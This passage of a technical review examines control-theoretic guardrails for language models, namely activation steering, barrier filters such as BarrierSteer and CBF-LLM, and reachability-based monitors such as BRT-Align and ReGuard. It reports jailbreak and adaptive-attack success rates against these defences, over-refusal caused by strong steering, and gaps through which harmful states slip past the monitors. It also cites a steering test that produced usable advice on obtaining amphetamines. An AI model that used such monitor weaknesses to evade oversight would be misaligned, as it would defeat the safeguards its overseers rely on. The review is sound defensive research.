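The distance $d$ is measured from the group's average, and a deviation counts for more in directions where the group varies little. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the group's own activations fall. The condition is a quadratic inequality in $\alpha$, so the controller can solve it with the quadratic formula at every layer and token. If no strength brings the activations into range, the controller uses the one that brings them closest.

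In one dimension, suppose the group follows a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so its normal range ends at about 5. The method would push an activation at 0 up by 5 and an activation at 3 up by 2, even though 3 is already the group's average. The rule determines how much steering the model can tolerate, which may be far more than the prompt needs.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their average results for open-ended text. A score of 1 means steering corrected every unwanted answer, and a negative score means it made matters worse.

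| Method | Correction score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA, which steers up to a threshold | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |

In-Distribution Steering corrected far more answers than either fixed strength, with only slightly higher perplexity. The comparison with MERA is less fair. MERA steers only when the measured feature is below a threshold, which Vogels and colleagues calibrated on spam text messages before applying it to unrelated behaviours. This may be why MERA oversteered in the refusal test, where its perplexity reached 27.5 on Llama-3.1-8B.

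The ceiling protects the quality of the text but does not guarantee that the text is harmless. In the refusal test, steering was meant to make models answer harmful requests. When asked how to obtain amphetamines from a doctor, Gemma-2-2B produced repeated fragments under MERA but gave fluent, usable advice under In-Distribution Steering.

The check also has gaps. To keep the distances meaningful, Vogels and colleagues reduce the activations to a few directions that explain 40% of their variation, so the check misses a push that leaves the normal range only in the other directions. They measure the range on the last token of each prompt, but the controller acts on the tokens of the answer, whose activations may be distributed differently.

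A designer could combine the ceiling with feedback by calculating the push needed to correct the measured error and capping it at the largest push the model can tolerate. If the needed push is 2 and the ceiling is 5, the controller applies 2. If the needed push is 7, a push of 5 will leave some of the harm in place, so the system should stop the answer or print a fixed refusal.

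## Keeping generation inside a safe region

A controller such as Activation-LQR, which steers towards a setpoint, also pulls back answers that are better than the setpoint. A designer who only wants to prevent harm can instead define a safe region and let the generation move freely within it. Control engineers do this with barrier functions to stop cars and robots from hitting things.

### The smallest correction that keeps a state safe

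A barrier function $b$ assigns each state a number that is non-negative in the safe region and negative outside it. Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, not for the averages and measured outputs that the letter denoted earlier, and $u$ is the change in $h$ over the next step. The barrier condition is

$$\nabla b(h)^\top u + \alpha\, b(h) \ge 0$$

The first term is the first-order change in $b$ that the move would cause. The condition therefore limits how fast $b$ may fall, and the limit tightens as the state approaches the boundary. The designer chooses the positive number $\alpha$.

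If the model proposes a move $u_0$, the controller replaces it with the closest move that satisfies the condition:

$$u^* = u_0 + \frac{\max\big(0,\ -\nabla b^\top u_0 - \alpha b\big)}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\,\nabla b$$

When the proposal is already acceptable, the fraction is zero and the controller does nothing. Otherwise, the controller moves the proposal in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest, just far enough to make it acceptable. The formula assumes the controller can make corrections of any size.

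Suppose a state has two numbers and the barrier is $b(h) = 1 - h_1$, so the state is safe when its first number is at most 1. At $h = (0.9, 0.3)$, the barrier value is 0.1. The model's original move is $(0.3, 0.2)$, which would raise the first number to 1.2. The gradient of $b$ is $(-1, 0)$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the condition becomes $-u_1 + 0.05 \ge 0$, and the filter changes the move to $(0.05, 0.2)$. The second number still moves by 0.2 because the barrier doesn't depend on it.

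If the model keeps proposing the same move, the distance to the boundary halves at every step, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, and never reaches zero. If the boundary is flat, each step keeps at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the distance. So for any $\alpha$ up to 1, a trajectory that starts in the safe region stays there, which makes the region forward invariant.

This argument can fail for steps of finite size when the boundary is curved, because the first-order estimate is accurate only for very small moves. Suppose the safe region is a disc, with $b(h) = 1 - \|h\|^2$. The state $(0.9, 0.3)$ again has a barrier value of 0.1. For the same proposal and $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the move $(0.02, 0.107)$. By the first-order estimate, this move should end exactly on the boundary, but the true barrier value is −0.012, so the new state is slightly outside the disc.

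A language model generates text in whole tokens, so its controller needs some margin for error. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary barrier filters provide none, because they count a trajectory as safe however close it comes to the boundary. Their filter keeps a fixed margin from the boundary. If the score it uses is never wrong by more than 0.05, a margin of 0.08 keeps the true score at least 0.03 inside the safe region.

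### What alpha does on each side of the boundary

The same $\alpha$ can make the filter stricter or looser, depending on where the state is. The table shows what the condition requires of the first number's next move for the flat boundary at 1.

| $\alpha$ | Inside, at 0.9 | Outside, at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | May rise by at most 0.001 | Must fall by at least 0.002 |
| 0.1 | May rise by at most 0.01 | Must fall by at least 0.02 |
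| 0.5 | May rise by at most 0.05 | Must fall by at least 0.1 |
| 1 | May rise by at most 0.1 | Must fall by at least 0.2 |

Inside the region, a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter more lenient by letting the state get closer to the boundary. Outside it, a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter push the state back harder. Even a tiny $\alpha$ stops the state from moving further away from the region, but the state then returns very slowly. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a violation takes 69 steps to halve.

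*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) calls $\alpha = 1$ the mildest setting, whereas *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger $\alpha$ as more aggressive. Each description is correct for its own method, because CBF-LLM is designed to keep safe text safe and Barrier Steering acts only after the state has left the safe region.

### A flat boundary at every layer

An early method for language models used the simplest possible boundary. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, trained a linear probe at each layer, which is a simple classifier that estimates from the activations $x$ how likely the text is to be toxic. If $w$ is the probe's direction from toxic to non-toxic, the estimate is $1/(1 + e^{w^\top x})$. The designer chooses a limit $p$. Whenever the estimate exceeds it, the method, called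 LiSeCo, adds

$$\theta = \frac{\log(1/p - 1) - w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

This is the shortest push that brings the estimate down to $p$. It equals the barrier correction with $\alpha = 1$ and no proposed move for a state outside a flat boundary, so it removes the whole violation in one step. Suppose $w$ has length 2 and the probe estimates a toxicity of 50%, which means $w^\top x = 0$. A limit of 10% then requires a push of length 1.10, and a limit of 1% requires 2.30.

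Ideally, LiSeCo would minimize the total effort of its pushes across all layers. That problem has no closed-form solution because the layers are nonlinear, so LiSeCo minimizes the effort at each layer separately. The resulting pushes satisfy every limit but may be larger than necessary, because the calculation ignores how later layers will change them.

The tests used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The probes were trained on 30,000 human-labeled online comments and classified 86% to 90% of unseen comments correctly. The main comparison covered prompts to which the unsteered model had given a toxic reply, 25 for Llama and 37 for each of the others. LiSeCo kept the probes' scores below $p$, as the formula implies. A separate toxicity classifier also flagged fewer texts as $p$ fell, and with $p = 0.01$ the method did about as well on Llama as instruction tuning. LiSeCo increased the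 time per token by 8% to 17%.

On Llama and Pythia, however, the separate classifier flagged a larger share of texts than $p$. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and a negligible 0.06 for Pythia. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned toxicity only approximately. Steering may make this worse because a probe, like RE-Control's value network, is probably less reliable on activations that the controller has changed. The guarantee that the paper describes as holding "in probability" applies to the probability estimated by the probe.

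### Removing tokens that lower the score too far

CBF-LLM applies the barrier condition to the text instead of the activations. A classifier gives the text so far, $x$, a score $s(x)$ that is non-negative if the text is acceptable. The filter keeps a token $a$ only if

$$s(x + a) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,s(x)$$

The filter sets the probability of every token it rejects to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. It scores each candidate text directly, so it needs no gradient and avoids the error of a first-order approximation.

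If the current score is 0.4, the filter with $\alpha = 0.3$ rules out any token that would take the score below 0.28, while $\alpha = 1$ rules out only tokens that would make it negative. If the current score is −0.4, $\alpha = 1$ is stricter because the next token must bring the score back to at least zero, while with $\alpha = 0.3$ it only has to raise the score to at least −0.28.

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, prove that no other rule enforces the condition with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. Let $A$ be the set of permitted tokens, $P(A)$ their total original probability, and $p_A$ the original distribution after removing the other tokens and rescaling. For any distribution $q$ that uses only permitted tokens,

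$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_A) - \log P(A)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = p_A$, so rescaling is the smallest change, with a divergence of $-\log P(A)$. In the example about cleaning a sink, removing "bleach" gives "water" a probability of 0.73 and "soda" 0.27, and the divergence is 0.09. Tilting would have left "bleach" with some probability under any finite harm penalty.

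The experiments aimed for positive sentiment, which is easier to score than safety. In the 2024 study, Llama 3 8B continued a single sentence 100 times. A plain blocklist ($\alpha = 1$) rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per text, compared with 138 for $\alpha = 0.8$ and 162 for $\alpha = 0.3$. Keeping away from the boundary may have left fewer bad candidates to reject later. The 2025 study used 50 openings from Reddit, and the advantage largely disappeared:

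| $\alpha$ | Tokens rejected per text | Positivity | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.242 | 0.375 |
| 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.368 | 0.358 |
| 0.8 | 299 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 469 | 0.363 | 0.364 |
| 0.4 | 335 | 0.350 | 0.347 |
| 0.2 | 575 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| 0 | 10,500 | 0.660 | 0.324 |

Another language model judged positivity and naturalness. No setting except $\alpha = 0$ did much better than the blocklist, so limiting the rate of approach added little in this test. With $\alpha = 0$ the score cannot fall, and one continuation ended in a string of cheerful hashtags. The filter's own classifier rated the text positive at every step, as the rule requires, but for most settings the judge's positivity score rose only from 0.24 to about 0.36.

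Testing one token at a time also blocks sentences that start badly and end well. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example of a sentence that calls someone clumsy and then praises their aspirations. Their multi-step version generates three tokens before testing the result, and resamples until enough candidates pass. With two candidates at each step, all of its texts ended up positive, compared with 70% for a method that kept the better of two continuations. However, the model could keep resampling for a long time if a prompt has few acceptable continuations. RBCBF, presented at ICML in 2026, instead returns to an earlier point in the text, chosen by how risk has built up, and corrects the token probabilities from there.

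### BarrierSteer's learned boundaries

Tran and colleagues return to activations but replace LiSeCo's flat boundaries with curved ones. Their method, BarrierSteer, learns the boundaries from 320 harmful requests in HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark. They rewrote the requests with nine attack methods, including greedy coordinate gradient and jailbreaks written by people, and collected each model's answers. A classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and every token's layer 20 activations were given the label of the whole answer.

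This gives about 2.75 million training examples per model from only 320 requests. It also labels the harmless opening words of a dangerous answer as unsafe. The barrier may therefore learn to trigger before any harm appears, but it could also learn to trigger on innocent phrases that open such answers.

The barrier consists of four small neural networks, $b_1$ to $b_4$. Training penalises them if any of the four is negative for a safe state, or if none of them is clearly negative for an unsafe one. A state counts as safe only when all four values are non-negative. BarrierSteer merges them with the log-sum-exp formula, a smooth version of the minimum:

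$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

If two barriers have values of 0.3 and 0.1, the merged value $B$ is 0.10 for $\kappa = 100$ and 0.087 for $\kappa = 10$. $B$ is never above the smallest $b_k$, so the state satisfies every barrier whenever $B$ is non-negative. However, $B$ can be negative even when every barrier is positive. In this example, it is −0.50 for $\kappa = 1$. With $K$ barriers, $B$ can be as much as $\ln K/\kappa$ below the smallest $b_k$.

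The barrier condition also needs a proposed move. BarrierSteer uses the change in activations from the previous token to the current one, $u_0 = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The network computes $h_t$ before the controller edits it, so $u_0$ is known rather than predicted. If every barrier is non-negative at $h_t$, the controller leaves $h_t$ unchanged. Otherwise, it computes $u^*$ from the closed-form formula, using the value and gradient of $B$ at $h_t$, and replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u^*$.

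The correction is larger than $\alpha$ times the violation because the controller measures the violation at the current state but starts the move from the previous one. It therefore cancels the whole outward move, then shifts the state inward by $\alpha$ times the violation. For example, with the flat boundary at 1, a move from $(0.9, 0.3)$ to $(1.2, 0.5)$ violates the barrier by 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first coordinate must end 0.1 below its previous value, so the steered state is $(0.8, 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it is $(0.898, 0.5)$, which is still well inside the boundary.

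Even a tiny $\alpha$ is therefore enough if the previous state was safe. But if the previous state was also at 1.2, there is no outward move to cancel, and $\alpha = 0.01$ removes only 1% of the violation.

### Known attacks and an attack that adapts

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests held out of training. They used the same nine attack methods, plus an adaptive attack that searches for prompts that work against the steered model itself. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, and general ability partly with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell shows the result without steering, then with it.

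| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

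BarrierSteer's results against known attacks are strong. With SaP, the closest earlier method, which uses flat boundaries and searches for each correction by gradient descent, attacks still succeeded 23.9% of the time on Ministral-8B. The adaptive attack better indicates what a determined attacker could do, and it still succeeded about one time in five against BarrierSteer on Ministral-8B. On Gemma-2-9B, it is doubtful that BarrierSteer helped against this attack at all. The 53% success rate varied by 23 points between runs, and the rate was between 64% and 73% at the other steering strengths.

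The barrier's effectiveness varied between runs. On Ministral-8B, known attacks succeeded an average of 0.83% of the time over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.86 points. Since a success rate cannot be negative, that much spread around so low a mean is possible only if four runs had almost no successes and one had about 4%. In that run, an attack called AutoDAN succeeded on nearly a third of the requests. An operator will deploy the barrier from a single run, and so needs to test that specific barrier.

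BarrierSteer's gain seems to come from fitting the direction and size of the push to the state, as well as from detecting unsafe states. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues also used the learned barrier to decide when to apply two fixed steering methods. The attack success rate was 18.2% with Activation Addition and 12.5% with Directional Ablation, compared with zero for BarrierSteer.

BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds to correct a token on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 for SaP. This 79-fold speedup applies only to the steering calculation on tokens that trigger it. Answering a full set of direct requests took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP, so BarrierSteer was 2.6 times as fast as SaP overall.

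### How strongly to push

The best evidence on steering strength comes from a sweep over $\alpha$ on Qwen2-1.5B that kept the barrier type fixed and varied only the strength of the correction.

| $\alpha$ | Known attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
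| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 66.5% | 45.9% | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 74.1% | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

Against known attacks, the weakest setting, $\alpha = 0.001$, already gave almost all of the protection. The method's theorem cannot explain this, because at that setting it guarantees only a 0.1% reduction in a violation per correction. A more likely cause is that the method also cancels outward movement. Changing $\alpha$ had a much larger effect on the adaptive attack, which would make sense if that attack tends to put the model outside the safe region from the start, where there is little outward movement to cancel.

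Increasing the strength $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 raises over-refusal from 29% to 77% and lowers MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 37.8%. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the model loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. Much of the extra protection may come from indiscriminate refusal, since a model that refuses three quarters of harmless requests will refuse many harmful ones too. Of the settings tested, 0.01 looks best for this model. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 halves the success rate of the adaptive attack but doubles over-refusal, and both figures vary widely between runs.

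Qwen2-1.5B's GSM8K accuracy had already halved at the weakest setting, which contradicts the paper's claim that BarrierSteer preserves utility. The barrier may not be the cause, because Activation Addition, Directional Ablation and SaP all lowered the model's accuracy to between 12% and 13%. Similar losses from such different methods suggest a common fault, perhaps in how the steered model was run on this test. The claim holds better for the other three models at the settings in the main comparison.

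Those settings differ between models. The paper gives $\alpha = 0.01$ for all the main results, but only the Qwen2-1.5B results match the figures for that value in its full sweep. The results for the other three models match the figures for $\alpha = 0.1$. The difference is large for Ministral-8B, where at 0.01 known attacks would succeed 8.6% of the time and the adaptive attack 61.3%. At 0.2, the same model's over-refusal rises to 68% and its GSM8K accuracy falls to 10%, so its headline result depends on a fairly narrow range of $\alpha$. Gemma-2-9B tolerates much stronger steering, with over-refusal of only 34% at $\alpha = 1$. A designer has to tune $\alpha$ for each model, on prompts that are not part of the final test.

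### Combining barriers for different harms

Separate barriers would let an operator add protection against a new kind of harm without retraining the existing ones. To test this, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories, such as fraud, cyberattacks and private information, and used them on Qwen2-1.5B with $\alpha = 1$. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, even though most prompts belonged to other categories. Merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%.

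That last figure depends on an extreme choice of $\kappa$. The test used $\kappa = 0.01$, which can put the merged value as much as $\ln 14/0.01 = 264$ below the smallest barrier. If all 14 barriers had equal values, each would have to reach 264 before the merged barrier stopped triggering a correction. With $\kappa = 50$, where the formula is close to the true minimum, the harmful rate was 7.6%, higher than the average for a single barrier.

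Enforcing all 14 conditions separately with a numerical solver gave a harmful rate of 1.8%, so combining barriers helps. But the further drop to 0.9% probably comes from pushing much harder than the 14 conditions require. The results include only the harmful rate, not how often the model refused harmless requests. In the earlier sweep on the same model, $\alpha = 1$ raised over-refusal to 77%.

### A guarantee about a learned score

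The theorem behind BarrierSteer shows that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for $B$ if the barriers are smooth and the finite-difference description is accurate near the current state. The region where $B \ge 0$ is then locally forward invariant, and a state outside it moves closer to it. Tran and colleagues state that a single correction may not bring the state back inside.

More importantly, the guarantee applies to a learned score of the activations at layer 20, not to the harmfulness of the text. The remaining layers and the choice of tokens also affect the text, so activations with a safe score can still lead to a harmful sentence. The barrier was also trained on a limited set of answers, and it may give a safe score to a kind of harm missing from them. The controller would then never act, and raising $\alpha$ would make no difference.

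Descriptions of these methods often blur this distinction. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a review, describes CBF-LLM's filter as "ensuring the generated text will not violate specified safety constraints", which is true only if the constraint is the classifier's score. A score can also be a barrier function without measuring harm, because the term means only that some permitted input can always satisfy the condition. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves, for a continuous-time model of a transformer, that controlling the first token gives almost any well-behaved score this property. A score that measured a text's politeness could therefore qualify as well as one that measured its danger.

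## Acting before harm becomes unavoidable

A barrier filter works only if the correction it requires is among the permitted inputs. When inputs have a size limit, a state can look safe even though no sequence of permitted inputs will keep it safe.

In the toy risk score $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$ from before, suppose each push $u_k$ is limited to 0.2 in either direction and harm begins when the score exceeds 2. As in the earlier example of a short-sighted planner, once the score is above 1, it grows by more than the largest push can offset. Starting from 1.1, pushing down by 0.2 at every step only delays the crossing of 2 from the fourth step to the 13th.

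An alarm at 1.8 comes too late, since even the largest allowed push at each step takes the score to 1.96 and then 2.15. A barrier filter with its boundary at 2 has the same problem. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the barrier condition at 1.8 requires a push of 0.26, which is over the limit. With $\alpha = 1$, it requires only 0.16, but that push takes the score to exactly 2, and the next push would have to be 0.4, which is also over the limit.

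A score of 1.1 makes harm unavoidable only if the generation runs for at least 13 more steps. A chatbot's controller can also end the answer early, so for plain text the point of no return matters mainly when the controller has to steer the answer to a useful end. It matters more for an agent, a model that takes actions such as driving or buying things, because a car keeps moving if the model driving it declines to answer.

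### The reachability value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the method control engineers use to find this boundary. Let $h(s)$ be the safety margin of state $s$, which is negative once harm has occurred. In the toy system, $h = 2 - x$. The value function is

$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

where $a$ is a permitted input and $f(s,a)$ is the next state. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, define $V$ equivalently as the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best from now on. The equation takes a minimum instead of adding up costs because a safe ending cannot make up for a collision halfway. If $V(s)$ is negative, harm will follow whatever the controller does.

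To compute $V$, start with $V = h$ and apply the equation repeatedly. Each round looks one step further ahead.

| Score | Margin $h$ | $V$ after 2 rounds | $V$ after 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.15 | −7.56 |

With enough rounds, $V$ becomes negative for every score above 1. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) points out that the remaining region is the largest that any controller can make forward invariant. No valid barrier can therefore allow a larger region, so a designer can also use the value function to decide where to put a barrier. If the toy barrier is $1 - x$ instead of $2 - x$, no state inside it needs a push larger than 0.2.

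### Learning the value function from hidden representations

A table like this is impossible for a camera image or a network's activations, which consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, worked instead with a world model, a network that compresses a robot's observations into a hidden representation $z$ and predicts how each action will change it. They trained a classifier on labelled failures to supply $h(z)$. They then learned $V$ by reinforcement learning on futures that the world model generated, using the rule

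$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,h(z) + \gamma \min\{h(z),\ \max_a V(z')\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next representation and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. This discount makes repeated updates converge to a single solution.

The discount can also misplace the boundary, because it gives less weight to distant harm. In the toy system, $\gamma = 0.8$ gives $V = 1 - 5(x-1)$ for scores above 1. This puts the learned boundary at 1.2, so a score of 1.1 gets a value of 0.5, as if it were safe, even though harm is already unavoidable. Any $\gamma$ of at least 5/6 puts the boundary back at 1. If harm develops slowly, $\gamma$ has to be close to 1.

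In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. During a failed attempt, the classifier detected failure at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen, but the value function $V$ became negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 attempts, a filter that switched to the safest known action when $V$ was low reduced topplings from 36% to 20% and raised clean successes from 64% to 80%.

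### Early warnings for language models

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied the idea to text with a method called BRT-Align. Their state is the activation vector of the latest token at layer 20. The margin $h$ is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on tweets. They had each language model complete a large set of prompts, then trained a small network to predict the lowest margin that the rest of the completion would reach.

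Karnik and Bansal's value function leaves out the maximum over actions, so it predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. It gives an early warning but doesn't show whether the point of no return has passed, because that depends on what an intervention could still achieve. In the toy system, a score of 0.5 crosses 2 at the eighth step if left alone, so this kind of value function would flag it, even though a push of 0.1 per step is enough to hold it. Karnik and Bansal describe harm in flagged states as inevitable, but their own steering results show that it can often be prevented.

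On Llama 2 7B, the monitor flagged 98% of the completions that became offensive and wrongly flagged 25% of those that didn't. Without steering, at most 14% of the model's completions were offensive on any of the three test sets. At these rates, about six in ten alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a mild correction, but not if it stops the model from finishing its answer.

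Karnik and Bansal put the average warning at 7 to 10 tokens before the harm. But their table shows how far into the completion the first correct alarm came, which was 7 to 12 tokens on average for the five models. A monitor that raises many false alarms will also tend to raise its correct ones early.

When the value falls below a threshold, BRT-Align tries random changes to the activations, up to a maximum length, and applies the one with the highest predicted value. The table covers only prompts that led to offensive text without steering. RE-Control is the earlier method that follows the slope of a learned value function. Coherence is the similarity between prompt and response.

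| Model | Safe with RE-Control | Safe with BRT-Align | Coherence (RE-Control, BRT-Align) | Maximum push | Longest activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 0.56, 0.47 | 100 | 80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 73% | 0.60, 0.52 | 120 | 3,024 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 0.56, 0.42 | 80 | 218 |
| Falcon-7B | 17% | 54% | 0.60, 0.56 | 120 | 118 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 0.53, 0.49 | 4,000 | 14,144 |

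BRT-Align made far more of these completions safe, and it ran about three to six times as fast as RE-Control because it needs no gradients. However, the last two columns don't fit the paper's description of its pushes as minimal. On Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, a push could be longer than any activation vector the researchers measured. The filter intervenes selectively, but it can replace most of the state when it does. One steered answer nonsensically asked the reader to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

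The safety rates also come from the classifier that supplied the training signal, so they don't show whether an independent judge would agree. The only harm this classifier detects is offensive language.

It is also unclear whether such a monitor predicts the answer at all. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports three negative results, across three model families, for attempts to detect harmful text or actions from internal activations before the model produces them. The same doubt applies to BRT-Align because its experiments always choose the most likely token. Each prompt therefore has only one completion, and a monitor could score well by recognising the kinds of prompt that usually lead to offensive completions. A stricter test would sample several completions of the same prompt and check whether the monitor can tell the safe ones from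 the offensive ones.

### Recovery instead of refusal

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, keep the maximum over actions and apply the method to agents. Their guardrail, ReGuard, checks each action an agent proposes. If the learned value of the action is positive, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces the action with the one that has the highest value. The margin comes from outcomes in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, so no classifier is needed to judge the wording. Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard by training Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, with reinforcement learning.

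In the main test, a model read a text description of a car's position and the obstacles around it, then chose to steer left, right or straight ahead.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |

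GPT-5's low score is weak evidence about current models, or even about GPT-5 when it has time to reason. The third row is more informative because that model was also trained for safety, but on judgements of individual actions instead of eventual outcomes.

A second experiment isolates the effect of timing. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash and to stop the simulation if so. Few runs ended in a crash, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. They then paired the same monitor with a recovery driver that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole route. The success rate still hardly improved, because the alarms came too late for even a good driver to save the car. ReGuard trains its monitor and recovery policy together, so its alarms come while that policy can still recover.

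The other tests are smaller or more artificial. A shopping agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items, so removing a few cheap ones first could make the target unreachable. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model it was built from succeeded from five. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. However, its prompt included the correct steering action, and it intervened at 62% of steps. When the simulated driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

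ReGuard's most serious error is overestimating how often it can recover. In the main driving test, it approved 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. An operator can compensate by setting the intervention threshold somewhat above zero, as Nakamura and colleagues did when they used 0.4 in their block task, but this leads to more interventions.

ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports reliable outcomes, which many tasks lack. TRIAD, a guardrail described in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), explains in words what is wrong with a plan, and the agent revises the plan before acting. It needs no learned value function. On two sets of agent tests, this approach reduced the average attack success rate to 10.42%. It suits tasks such as handling email, where the agent can pause to revise its plan. It does not calculate how much time is left,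 so it is a poor substitute when the situation changes during the revision.

### Unfamiliar states and wrong world models

A learned value function is only as accurate as the predictions it is based on. If the toy system's true growth factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the point of no return is 0.67, and a filter designed for 1.2 will accept scores between 0.67 and 1 even though harm is already unavoidable.

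Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model that had no training data on a car entering one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted such a drive, the imagined car jumped out of the zone to a safe place. A value function trained on these predictions would rate the drive as safe.

UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next state and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure that it must avoid. In a block-pulling task, 41% of runs failed without a filter, 30% with an ordinary learned filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%.

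However, all the networks can be wrong in the same way, so disagreement is not a reliable sign of error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) drove a simulated car into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks continued to agree until the car crashed. Another method, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), raises the intervention threshold when the learned values prove too optimistic at the next step. It also missed the change, because the values and the targets used to check them came from the same wrong model.

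Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted state with the one that the sensors then report. Recent errors set a radius $q$, and the filter uses the worst value within that distance of the next prediction $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le q} V(z)$$

In the toy system, if recent predictions were off by 0.1 and the next predicted score is 0.95, the true score could be 1.05, so the filter acts immediately. In a simulated task with a robot arm, an ordinary learned filter intervened only after a vase had tilted too far to save, while the new filter acted in time. On a real arm receiving delayed camera images, the new filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. In simulations with an altered world model, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled.

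The correction starts only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the first error is fatal. Its theorem is also weak at the simulation's settings. In a 100-step run, it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius at up to 47% of steps, and it does not bound the rate of harm.

These experiments used robots, and their results apply more to agents than to chatbots. BRT-Align is trained on completions from the model it will monitor, so it needs no separate world model, though new jailbreaks can still cause errors. An agent also has to predict how websites and people will behave, and that behavior can change after training.

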